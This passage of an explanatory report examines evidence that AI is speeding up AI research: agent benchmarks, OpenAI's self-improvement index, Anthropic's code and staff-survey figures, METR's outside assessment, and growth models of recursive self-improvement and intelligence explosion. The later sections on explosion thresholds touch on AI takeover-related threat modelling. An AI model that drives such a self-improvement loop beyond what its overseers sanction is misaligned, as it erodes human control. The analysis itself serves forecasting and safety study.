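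Karpathy's autoresearch, a greedy search, nearly matched the best agent, The AI Scientist v2. It improved on the starting methods by an average of 0.192, compared with 0.193 for The AI Scientist v2, where 1 is the whole range from the worst possible score to the best. The agents that did well tended to make progress early and to move far from the original code in a consistent direction. The variety of their solutions, the number of tokens they used and the time they took had no significant association with the result.

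Vals AI saw a similar result in its language model task, where GPT-5.6 Sol recorded 114 trials and finished behind most models, while Claude Fable 5.1 recorded 47 and came fourth. An automated researcher's most obvious advantage is that it can run more experiments, but this doesn't help much if it chooses them poorly.

FML-bench also introduces a seventh agent, which starts with greedy search and branches out when progress stalls. It beat the other six, but on the same benchmark that suggested the idea, so it needs testing on other benchmarks. One of the paper's researchers works at Weco, which built one of the six agents, so FML-bench is a somewhat less independent test of AIDE² than it appears.

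### OpenAI's self-improvement index

AI companies also have private benchmarks, which may be closer to their researchers' work but are much harder to check. OpenAI's launch page for the GPT-5.6 model family, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports an "RSI Index" and four tests of research skills. All figures are percentages.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
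| Debugging research systems | 50.0 | 50.8 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| KernelGen (writing GPU code) | 29.3 | 22.4 | 49.2 | 61.1 |
| NanoGPT | 2.65 | 1.66 | 14.5 | 9.69 |
| PostTrainBench Lite (improving another model) | 38.8 | 29.6 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| RSI Index | 41.7 | 41.9 | 56.3 | 57.9 |

Sol scores much higher than GPT-5.5 on every test, but it is less clear what the index measures. The plain average of the four tests is 47.3 for Sol and 30.2 for GPT-5.5, both well below the index. Luna has a slightly higher index than GPT-5.5, even though it scores lower on three tests and only 0.8 points higher on the fourth. No weighted average of the four tests gives the published index for all four models, so the index must include other tests or rescale these.

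OpenAI's launch page doesn't give the formula or a full list of tests. It also gives no score for human researchers, so the 57.9 per cent doesn't show how close the model is to replacing them. The NanoGPT percentages have no stated unit, and they can't be compared directly with the 9.3 per cent in NanoGPT-Bench.

The index is also hard to follow over time. The results tables in OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, don't include it, and there is no public figure for GPT-6.2 to compare with Sol's 57.9. OpenAI does say whether each model reaches the "High" threshold for self-improvement in its safety framework. The threshold is a cruder measure than the index, but OpenAI has said what it is supposed to mean, which is roughly that a model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), no model in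 that family reached it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached it in November, the first model OpenAI had released to do so, but that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not.

### Where agents stand now

The Vals RSI Index is the best public guide to current agents because it tests 27 models on the same four tasks. The models include Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, but not GPT-6.2. Agents train a small language model, compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, improve the harness of an AI judge that grades web apps, and post-train an open model to answer finance questions. Low scores go out of date quickly, as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, shows.

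| Task | Starting point | Reference | GPT-5.2 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression (bits per byte, lower is better) | 2.92 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 1.25 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Language model training (bits per byte, lower is better) | 1.370 | 0.850 | 0.991 | 0.823 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Judge harness (agreement with human graders) | 50% | 93.6% | 58.7% | 81.5% (GPT-6 Sol) |
| Post-training (score on finance questions) | 35.4% | 59.4% | 9.8% | 44.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

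By November 2026 the best models had overtaken GPT-5.2 on all four tasks. They had also passed the reference on one task and nearly matched it on another, but were still far from it on the other two. The overall index averages the four tasks on a scale where 0.5 means matching the references. Fable 5.2 ranks first with about 0.38.

The two strong results come from tasks where an experiment gives a clear number quickly. In the compression task, some agents ran hundreds of quick tests on the beginning of the file before trying the whole file. The judge task gives much poorer feedback. The agent sees only its overall agreement on 12 apps, and the same harness can get noticeably different scores from one run to the next. Qwen 3.8 Max began resubmitting unchanged copies to measure this noise, which let it reject several changes that had looked like improvements.

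Post-training gives the slowest feedback, with long training runs and only 27 sample questions. Seven of the 27 models improved the open model they received, and 18 submitted something worse. Claude Opus 5 did well by first finding that the open model left out a required argument in about 84 per cent of its early search calls, then generating training examples aimed at that mistake. Fable 5.1 trained two new versions, found that neither gave better answers, and submitted the original weights with improved instructions, which raised the score from 35.4 to 40.0 per cent.

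The tasks also differ in how demanding their references are. For post-training the reference is a much newer AI model, and for the judge it is the highest agreement between any two human graders. The scale can also give credit for noise. GPT-6 Astra received 0.08 out of a possible 1 for raising the post-training score by 0.08 percentage points, an increase that is certainly noise. The judge results are based on 205 graded steps, so their standard error is about three points and the order of the top ten or so means little.

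### Who chooses the problem

Quick feedback and a clear measure are possible only after someone has chosen the problem. *ResearchGym* (2026) comes closer than the other benchmarks to testing a whole research cycle. It takes five published papers, keeps their data and scoring code, and removes the method that each paper introduced. The agent has to form a hypothesis, test it and use the results to decide what to try next. An agent running on GPT-5 beat the supplied baselines in only one of 15 runs. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and current models would probably do better because they have improved so much on other long tasks.

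But even in ResearchGym, people had already chosen a question worth answering and a way to measure the answer. Researchers at an AI company also have to decide which idea to test with an expensive training run, often before any reliable measure exists. No benchmark described here tests that choice, and building one would be hard because it can take years to judge whether a problem was worth choosing.

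People can easily mistake carrying out a plan for making one, as an example from OpenAI shows. The company announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained the smaller Luna on its own, from a brief prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* later added a clarification from OpenAI employee Jason Liu that most of the training configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and Sol had to adapt it to a smaller model and run it. Liu still called this "a huge deal", since it might have taken two staff researchers an extra two weeks.

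## Evidence from inside AI companies

The two weeks of staff time Liu mentions are evidence no benchmark can supply, because they concern work a company needed done. AI companies published much more evidence of this kind in 2026. They counted code and surveyed their researchers, and Anthropic let an outside group examine its internal records.

These numbers are easy to confuse. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of human researchers. The speed-up of overall progress is usually smaller, because models also improve when companies spend more on computing power. The amount of code written measures neither. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic reported three figures that could all be true at once: 8 times as much code per engineer, a median staff estimate of 4 times the output, and a speed-up of overall progress of well under a factor of 2.

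### Counting code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but the typical engineer merged 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

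Anthropic counts only production code that it can trace to Claude, so the 80 per cent figure is probably a little low. Tom's Hardware points out that the figures are unaudited and came out days after the company filed to go public. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Together, the two figures show why. Claude's lines alone come to more than six times what an engineer merged in 2024, so most of them can't be replacing code that people used to write. The value of these extra lines depends on what they do. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and if nobody was willing to spend four years on it, it was probably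 worth less than four years of an engineer's usual work.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that eight times the code still implies more than twice the research. The argument starts from a standard formula in economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

$$Y = q_c^{\,\beta}\, q_o^{\,1-\beta}$$

Here $Y$ is a researcher's output, $q_c$ is the amount of code, $q_o$ is the amount of everything else, such as thinking and planning experiments, and $\beta$ is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI. If code rises by a factor of $M$ and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of $M^\beta$. With $M = 8$ and half the time spent coding, that factor is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83.

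This formula may overstate how useful extra code is without more thinking to go with it. Kwa tried versions in which code and other work depend on each other more or less strongly, and the estimated gain stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. It changes little because researchers choose how to spend their time. If extra code were of little use, they would spend less time coding, and they would merge eight times as much code only if AI made coding more than 20 times as fast. That would free enough time for other work to keep the total gain about the same. Another version, in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, gives 2.33 to 2.66. Kwa settles on about 2.5, assuming that AI helps only with coding.

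The result is more sensitive to the share of time spent on coding, which Kwa sets at one half because most people who were asked found that reasonable. In the simple formula, a share of one third gives an uplift of 2, and 30 per cent gives 1.87.

Kwa also considers whether the new code is comparable with the old. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers' changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Dividing by the middle estimate of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4 and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more of the rise, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when the count was 2.5 times the baseline, and the count still reached 8 times the baseline in mid-2026.

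It is harder to estimate an upper limit for the effect of code that is barely useful, such as a web page showing the dependencies between a project's tasks, or of code that people write because writing it with AI is fun. Kwa thinks these effects would have to be very large to bring the uplift below 2, though others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) give a reason to be more sceptical. They found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. In Kwa's formula, those figures correspond to a $\beta$ of about 0.25, so eight times the code would mean only about 1.7 times the output. The comparison is crude because 180 per cent is the top of a range and a software release is very different from a research result. But much of the gain in coding is evidently lost before a product is released. Anthropic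 has found that review is one bottleneck, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

### Tests on the company's own work

Anthropic has also tried to measure the quality of Claude's work, using another copy of Claude to judge whether each session succeeded. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier.

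Anthropic also has each new model speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't translate into faster real training. The task is also much like the benchmark tasks that agents already do well, because it has a fixed goal and can be scored quickly.

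Anthropic also tested judgement, where it thinks people still have the advantage. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what to do next. A copy of Claude that knew how each session turned out then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It chose the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51 per cent of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time.

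Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had chosen badly, which makes any alternative look good, so the 64 per cent doesn't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement than the researchers. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, because every model faced the same 129 moments.

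Anthropic has also had Claude run a whole research project, on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant that the stronger model did only as well as the weak model alone, and 100 per cent meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about \$18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

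### What staff and companies report

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

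METR had already criticised an earlier survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on that survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence. It would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in the report.

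Self-reports can mislead even in large samples, because people can get even the direction of AI's effect on their speed wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. The trial used much older models, and the developers had little practice with them, so it doesn't show that AI slows down researchers now.

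Repeating the trial to check current self-reports has become difficult. METR reported in February 2026 that many developers would no longer take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. Those who refuse are probably among the people AI helps most, so a trial without them would understate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from \$150 an hour to \$50, and couldn't reliably measure how long developers spent on a task when they ran several agents at once.

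METR ran a clearer survey that separates speed from value. A researcher who uses AI to make a chart ten times faster, but would never have made it by hand, has gained a lot of speed and little value. According to Kwa, the participants, a wide range of engineers and researchers, reported an average uplift of about 2.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes three possible meanings of the fourfold claim. It could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, or that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees. It could also mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. This third reading is much stronger, because a team of four usually gets less done than one person working four times as fast.

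Redwood Research put the true figure for Mythos Preview, in the strongest sense, at about 1.55, or 1.75 for engineering work alone, and stressed that this was a rough guess. It asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it. It would also rather hear from employees who understand the different definitions than from a representative sample. Their answers would be more consistent, but people who have thought hard about AI progress may also have stronger expectations about what the answer should be.

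Self-reported gains have since risen sharply. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November 2026, Anthropic staff were informally reporting gains of about 12 times with the company's internal models. The models had improved a lot since the earlier reports, but nobody has measured how much such reports exaggerate.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an AI "research intern", which it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI both chose this goal and decided when it had met it, and "intern" could describe a wide range of work, from errands to experiments. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached the "High" threshold for self-improvement, which is more demanding than the intern goal. OpenAI's two statements are therefore consistent, but neither includes a measured speed-up.

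### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most of the evidence so far comes from AI companies reporting on themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is stronger evidence because outsiders chose the methods and drew the conclusions. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR was not paid, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

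METR's access was limited. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. METR used the company's scores for those models and the dates when most employees could start using them.

METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. To answer the first question, it used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model, so it can compare models from different years even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The size of a point is arbitrary, so the number of points gained per year is meaningful only in comparison with the gains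 of earlier years.

METR found that since October 2025 the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The table shows how the estimate varies with the way METR analysed the data. The last column uses METR's guess that about 80 per cent of the acceleration is due to AI. If the total pace is $r$ times the old one, AI alone would raise the pace to $1 + 0.8(r-1)$ times the old one.

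| Analysis | Recent pace compared with earlier | Pace due to AI alone, at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Lowest of the alternative analyses | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Highest of the alternative analyses | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |

METR's overall judgement was that the pace was "around twice" that of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) mentions disagreements within the team about the findings.

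METR offers two explanations for why the figure of 1.4 is so much lower. Anthropic may have understated how good its earlier models were, in which case part of the recent rise only corrects for that and 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so that including them distorts the trend. Which explanation is right matters a lot, because the acceleration at 1.4 would be less than half as large as at 1.9.

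The finding is also limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR warns that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Because its tasks suit agents so well, the index may show more acceleration than Anthropic's researchers would notice in the hardest parts of their jobs.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but much less confident about what does. It thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the current acceleration, and calls the 80 per cent figure a guess with substantial uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

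Mythos Preview illustrates those other factors. Its score was far above the earlier trend, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as attributing the gains it could identify to human research. The article also suggests that Mythos Preview may have used more computing power than the trend would predict, in which case the jump could be temporary. METR's finding on compute makes extra computing power a less likely explanation for the whole year, but human discoveries are harder to rule out.

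METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration. It also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon. So if AI did double the pace, it did so mostly by helping people.

The central figures surprised some forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate the same 1.7 for AI's contribution. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had put the chance of reaching that level by November below 4 per cent. A speed-up of that size would also require a much larger labour uplift, perhaps 10 times by Cotra's estimate. That is far above Redwood Research's guess for the spring, so either the models became much more useful in six months or at least one of the estimates is wrong.

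### What a reader can check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside readers might not have been able to settle the matter even if they had seen it.

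The graph of index scores is most of what remains public, and it includes some unnamed internal models. Their scores continue to rise quickly after the jump at Mythos Preview, which makes it hard to argue that there was a single jump and no other change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says one could argue this from the released models alone.

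They don't rule out a mixture of the two. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw the graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. The exercise was informal and left out the smaller Sonnet models, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of line when there are only a few models to fit. That choice also affects what to expect next, since a jump adds to the index only once.

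Readers can also compare the graph with outside data. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four public measures and found it in three. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Companies were also expanding reinforcement learning at the time. The fourth measure gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Progress may therefore have accelerated mainly where companies concentrated their training.

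In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) made another internal record public, Anthropic's pretraining loss curve. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Because it doesn't depend on benchmarks, companies can't improve it by tuning a model to particular tests. But it leaves out what models learn from reinforcement learning, so the curve could look unremarkable even if overall progress had doubled.

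Readers can't check the evidence for the 80 per cent figure or for the absence of bottlenecks, so they have to trust METR's judgement. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project and hasn't seen the full report, notes that the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI are among the redactions. One reason to trust METR's judgement is that, according to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't trying to confirm a prior view. But fifteen interviews with people at one company can't replace evidence that a second team could examine.

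### Cause, and whether the gain compounds

Even full access to Anthropic's records would not fully show how much of its progress AI caused, because nobody can observe the same company over the same year without AI. Its researchers might have had a good year anyway. An experiment could get closer to an answer by giving randomly chosen research teams a new internal model a few months later than the others, then comparing what the two groups achieve with the same computing budget. But the delay would set back a company that is racing its competitors, and because teams share their discoveries, the delayed group would benefit from the other group's work.

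Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research and development AI performs. This would help show whether progress speeds up after AI takes on more of the work. It wouldn't show that automation caused the speedup, since a company would also give AI more work as its models improved for unrelated reasons.

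METR's main estimate can detect a change in the pace of progress but not whether the gain compounds, because it compares one slope before October 2025 with one slope after it. If AI made research twice as fast and then kept it at that speed, the line on METR's graph would bend once and then stay straight, whereas it would keep getting steeper if better models kept making research faster. Splitting the past year into shorter periods to test for this would leave very few models in each.

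The published estimates have risen over time. Mowshowitz lists at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in a later document, and 1.9 from METR. All three estimate a trend over much the same period, and the last increase came from adding internal models to the data, so the rise doesn't show compounding from one period to the next.

A company could get stronger evidence by running an ignition test in which two equally staffed groups each build the next model, one using the newest research agent and the other using the previous one. Weco couldn't afford a decisive test even for a harness, and a company's test would cost more because it would have to pay for training runs.

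## Growth models and forecasts

METR's graph shows that Anthropic's progress sped up, but not whether the gain will compound. Researchers use growth models to work out under what conditions each improvement would speed up the next. Better AI does more research, but research also gets harder once people have made the easier discoveries, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

### Why research gets harder

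In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that research effort rose while research productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms (summarised in *From Grind to Grasp*, 2026). In the best-known case, computer chips, density kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress can therefore stay steady, or even accelerate, while each improvement takes more work, provided that total work grows fast enough.

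I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion doesn't necessarily follow, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", framed the problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment. The question is whether a system that uses its ability to improve itself gains enough new ability to make the next improvement at least as large. Yudkowsky argued that economic history understates these returns, because technology improved while the brains doing the research stayed the same. Bloom and colleagues' findings suggest lower returns,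 since the same growth also required more and more researchers.

### A simple model

Let $S$ be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a given set of chips can do with it. By one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, the training time needed to match GPT-2, efficiency rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If $E$ is research effort, the growth rate of $S$ is

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \propto E^{\lambda} S^{-\beta}.$$

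The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. If $\lambda = 1$, doubling the effort doubles the speed, and a lower value means researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly research gets harder. With $\beta = 0.7$ and constant effort, each doubling of $S$ cuts the growth rate by about 38 per cent, so a company can keep a steady pace only by hiring more people and buying more chips.

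If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. $E$ then grows in proportion to $S$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to $S^{\lambda-\beta}$. Growth speeds up if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.7$, each doubling of $S$ raises the growth rate by a factor of $2^{0.3}$, or about 23 per cent. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 4.7 years. The formula gives an infinite $S$ after 5.3 years, so it must stop applying before then.

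AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. Suppose that computing power stays fixed and that labour has a weight of $\alpha$ in research effort, so that $E$ is proportional to $S^{\alpha}$. Growth then speeds up only if $\alpha\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each doubling of $S$ lowers the growth rate by about 13 per cent, and ten doublings take about 20 years. The AI researchers are just as good in both cases, which differ only in how much the researchers' work depends on experiments.

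Even in the slower case, efficiency rises a thousandfold with no new chips, so a loop that fades in this technical sense can still change a great deal.

### What the estimates show

$\lambda$ and $\beta$ are hard to estimate separately, but their ratio is easier. When software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, $\lambda/\beta$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency, research staff and experimental compute have each tripled every year. This makes the ratio about 1, the border between software progress speeding up and slowing down.

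Eth and Davidson, in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, found that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts the ratio of the two rates above 1. They measured effort by the number of human researchers and left out the growth in computing power for experiments, so they attributed to researchers some progress that extra chips helped to make. Their ratio is therefore probably too high for a loop running on a fixed set of chips. They name fixed compute as one of the two main obstacles to an intelligence explosion.

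Cunningham and colleagues also ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without any more people or chips, is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\cdot c \cdot u > 1.$$

Here $c$ is the number of points a model gains on Epoch AI's capabilities index when software efficiency rises by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. Its estimated value is 6.5. The other term, $u$, is the proportional rise in research effort from one more index point. For the ratio to reach 1, $u$ has to be at least 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

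The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. If AI caused all of the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, research productivity rose about 9 per cent for each point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was getting stronger but was not yet self-sustaining.

That conclusion is fragile. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and Redwood Research's estimate of about 1.6 gives a gain of only about 3 per cent per point. But both per-point gains are averages over a period when AI went from helping little to helping a lot. If nearly all of a fourfold gain came with the last 8 points, the recent gain would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold.

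The threshold also depends on how fast software has been improving, and published estimates differ widely. Changing only that number in the formula gives these results:

| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | $\lambda/\beta$ | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, frontier models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (pretraining, the figure they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
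| 10 times (the whole training process) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 per cent is enough. In a note published by METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, another economist who co-wrote the paper, call its calibration "very loose". They think the least certain link is the extent to which better models speed up the discovery of better algorithms, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

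Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how much they spend running AI for their own research, which no outsider knows. OpenAI has said only that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

### Where a loop could stall

Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so adding a lot of labour wouldn't speed up progress enormously.

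The simple model may understate this problem, because it lets labour make up for missing compute without limit. A stricter formula is

$$E = \left(\alpha L^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $L$ is labour, $K$ is experimental compute, and a negative $\rho$ means that neither is much use without the other. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\rho = -1$, ten times the labour makes research only 1.8 times as fast, and no amount of labour can more than double it. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how well labour substitutes for compute in AI research was inconclusive.

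More efficient software could get around this constraint by reducing the compute each experiment needs, so that the same chips can run more experiments. If this effect is strong enough, effective experimental compute also grows with $S$, and the easier condition, $\lambda > \beta$, applies again. But this works only if small experiments are informative about large models. If researchers have to test ideas close to full scale, experiments get bigger as models do, and the compute savings disappear.

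Better algorithms may be useless without more training compute. The estimates of 1.5 and 2.5 times in the table come from work suggesting that recent discoveries helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals $\min(S, T)\cdot T$, where $T$ is training compute. If $T$ stops growing, better algorithms help only until $S$ reaches $T$. They also suggest a less discouraging explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected ever more compute, and would otherwise have looked for different ones.

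AI may also speed up only part of the work. If training has two equally expensive stages and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. You would expect one if agents are good at tuning GPU code, where a program running at 50 per cent of the chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast, but poor at finding new architectures. During a spurt, the graphs would look the same as they would at the start of a longer period of growth.

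### When improvements amplify

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the loop like an epidemic, in which the important number is how many new cases each case causes. The equivalent for AI research is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

The recursive gain, $a$, is how much an improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system, since some is lost, for example when code waits months for human review. The last term, $\sigma$, is how quickly research gets harder. If the whole expression is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, the effect shrinks.

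If progress is measured by the logarithm of $S$, the simple model is a special case, with $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}} = \alpha\lambda/\beta$. In the worked example, $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is 1.43 when AI supplies all the research effort and 0.71 when half of the weight is on fixed compute.

This formula doesn't include the pace of research. A company that doubles its budget may progress much faster without getting closer to the threshold. A company that crosses the threshold may continue to make ordinary-looking progress for some time.

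The length of the development cycle limits how fast the extra gain can grow. However fast the research, the growth rate can't exceed $\ln \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the time an improvement takes to feed back into research. If $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is 1.43 and $\tau$ is six months, an early gain would take about a year to double at that maximum rate. A laboratory that wanted a slower explosion could lengthen the cycle.

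Amplification can also end by itself, because $\sigma$ rises as researchers exhaust an approach. Eventually $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ falls below 1 again, unless somebody finds a new approach with more room for improvement. Companies can also cross the threshold together when none has crossed it alone. If each of two companies has a value of 0.8 from its own work and gets another 0.3 from the other's discoveries, the joint value is 1.1, so improvements amplify as they pass between the two.

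Burtsev simulates several cases. Without feedback, AI reaches broad human competence after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. Feedback too weak to cross the threshold still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. With the strongest feedback, AI reaches broad competence after 4.5 years and superintelligence less than six months later. These results illustrate the mechanism but have no value as forecasts, because nobody has measured $a$, $\chi$ or $\sigma$ and Burtsev chose values to produce different outcomes.

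The framework is more useful as a list of things to measure. Burtsev wants to know how much an improvement in research AI raises later research productivity, what fraction of that gain reaches the next system, how long a cycle takes, how quickly progress gets harder, and how much companies gain from one another's work. An ignition test measures something close to the first quantity. Weco's test covered only a harness, and its result was inconclusive. No AI company has published the first two quantities for its models.

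### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra works backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, to estimate how much AI must be multiplying the work of its researchers. The calculation has three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If training compute is growing no faster than before, software has to supply the whole acceleration, so it must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
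2. Software progress takes both labour and experimental compute. If they matter equally, making discoveries $r$ times as fast takes $r^2$ times the labour. That gives an uplift of 4 to 9.
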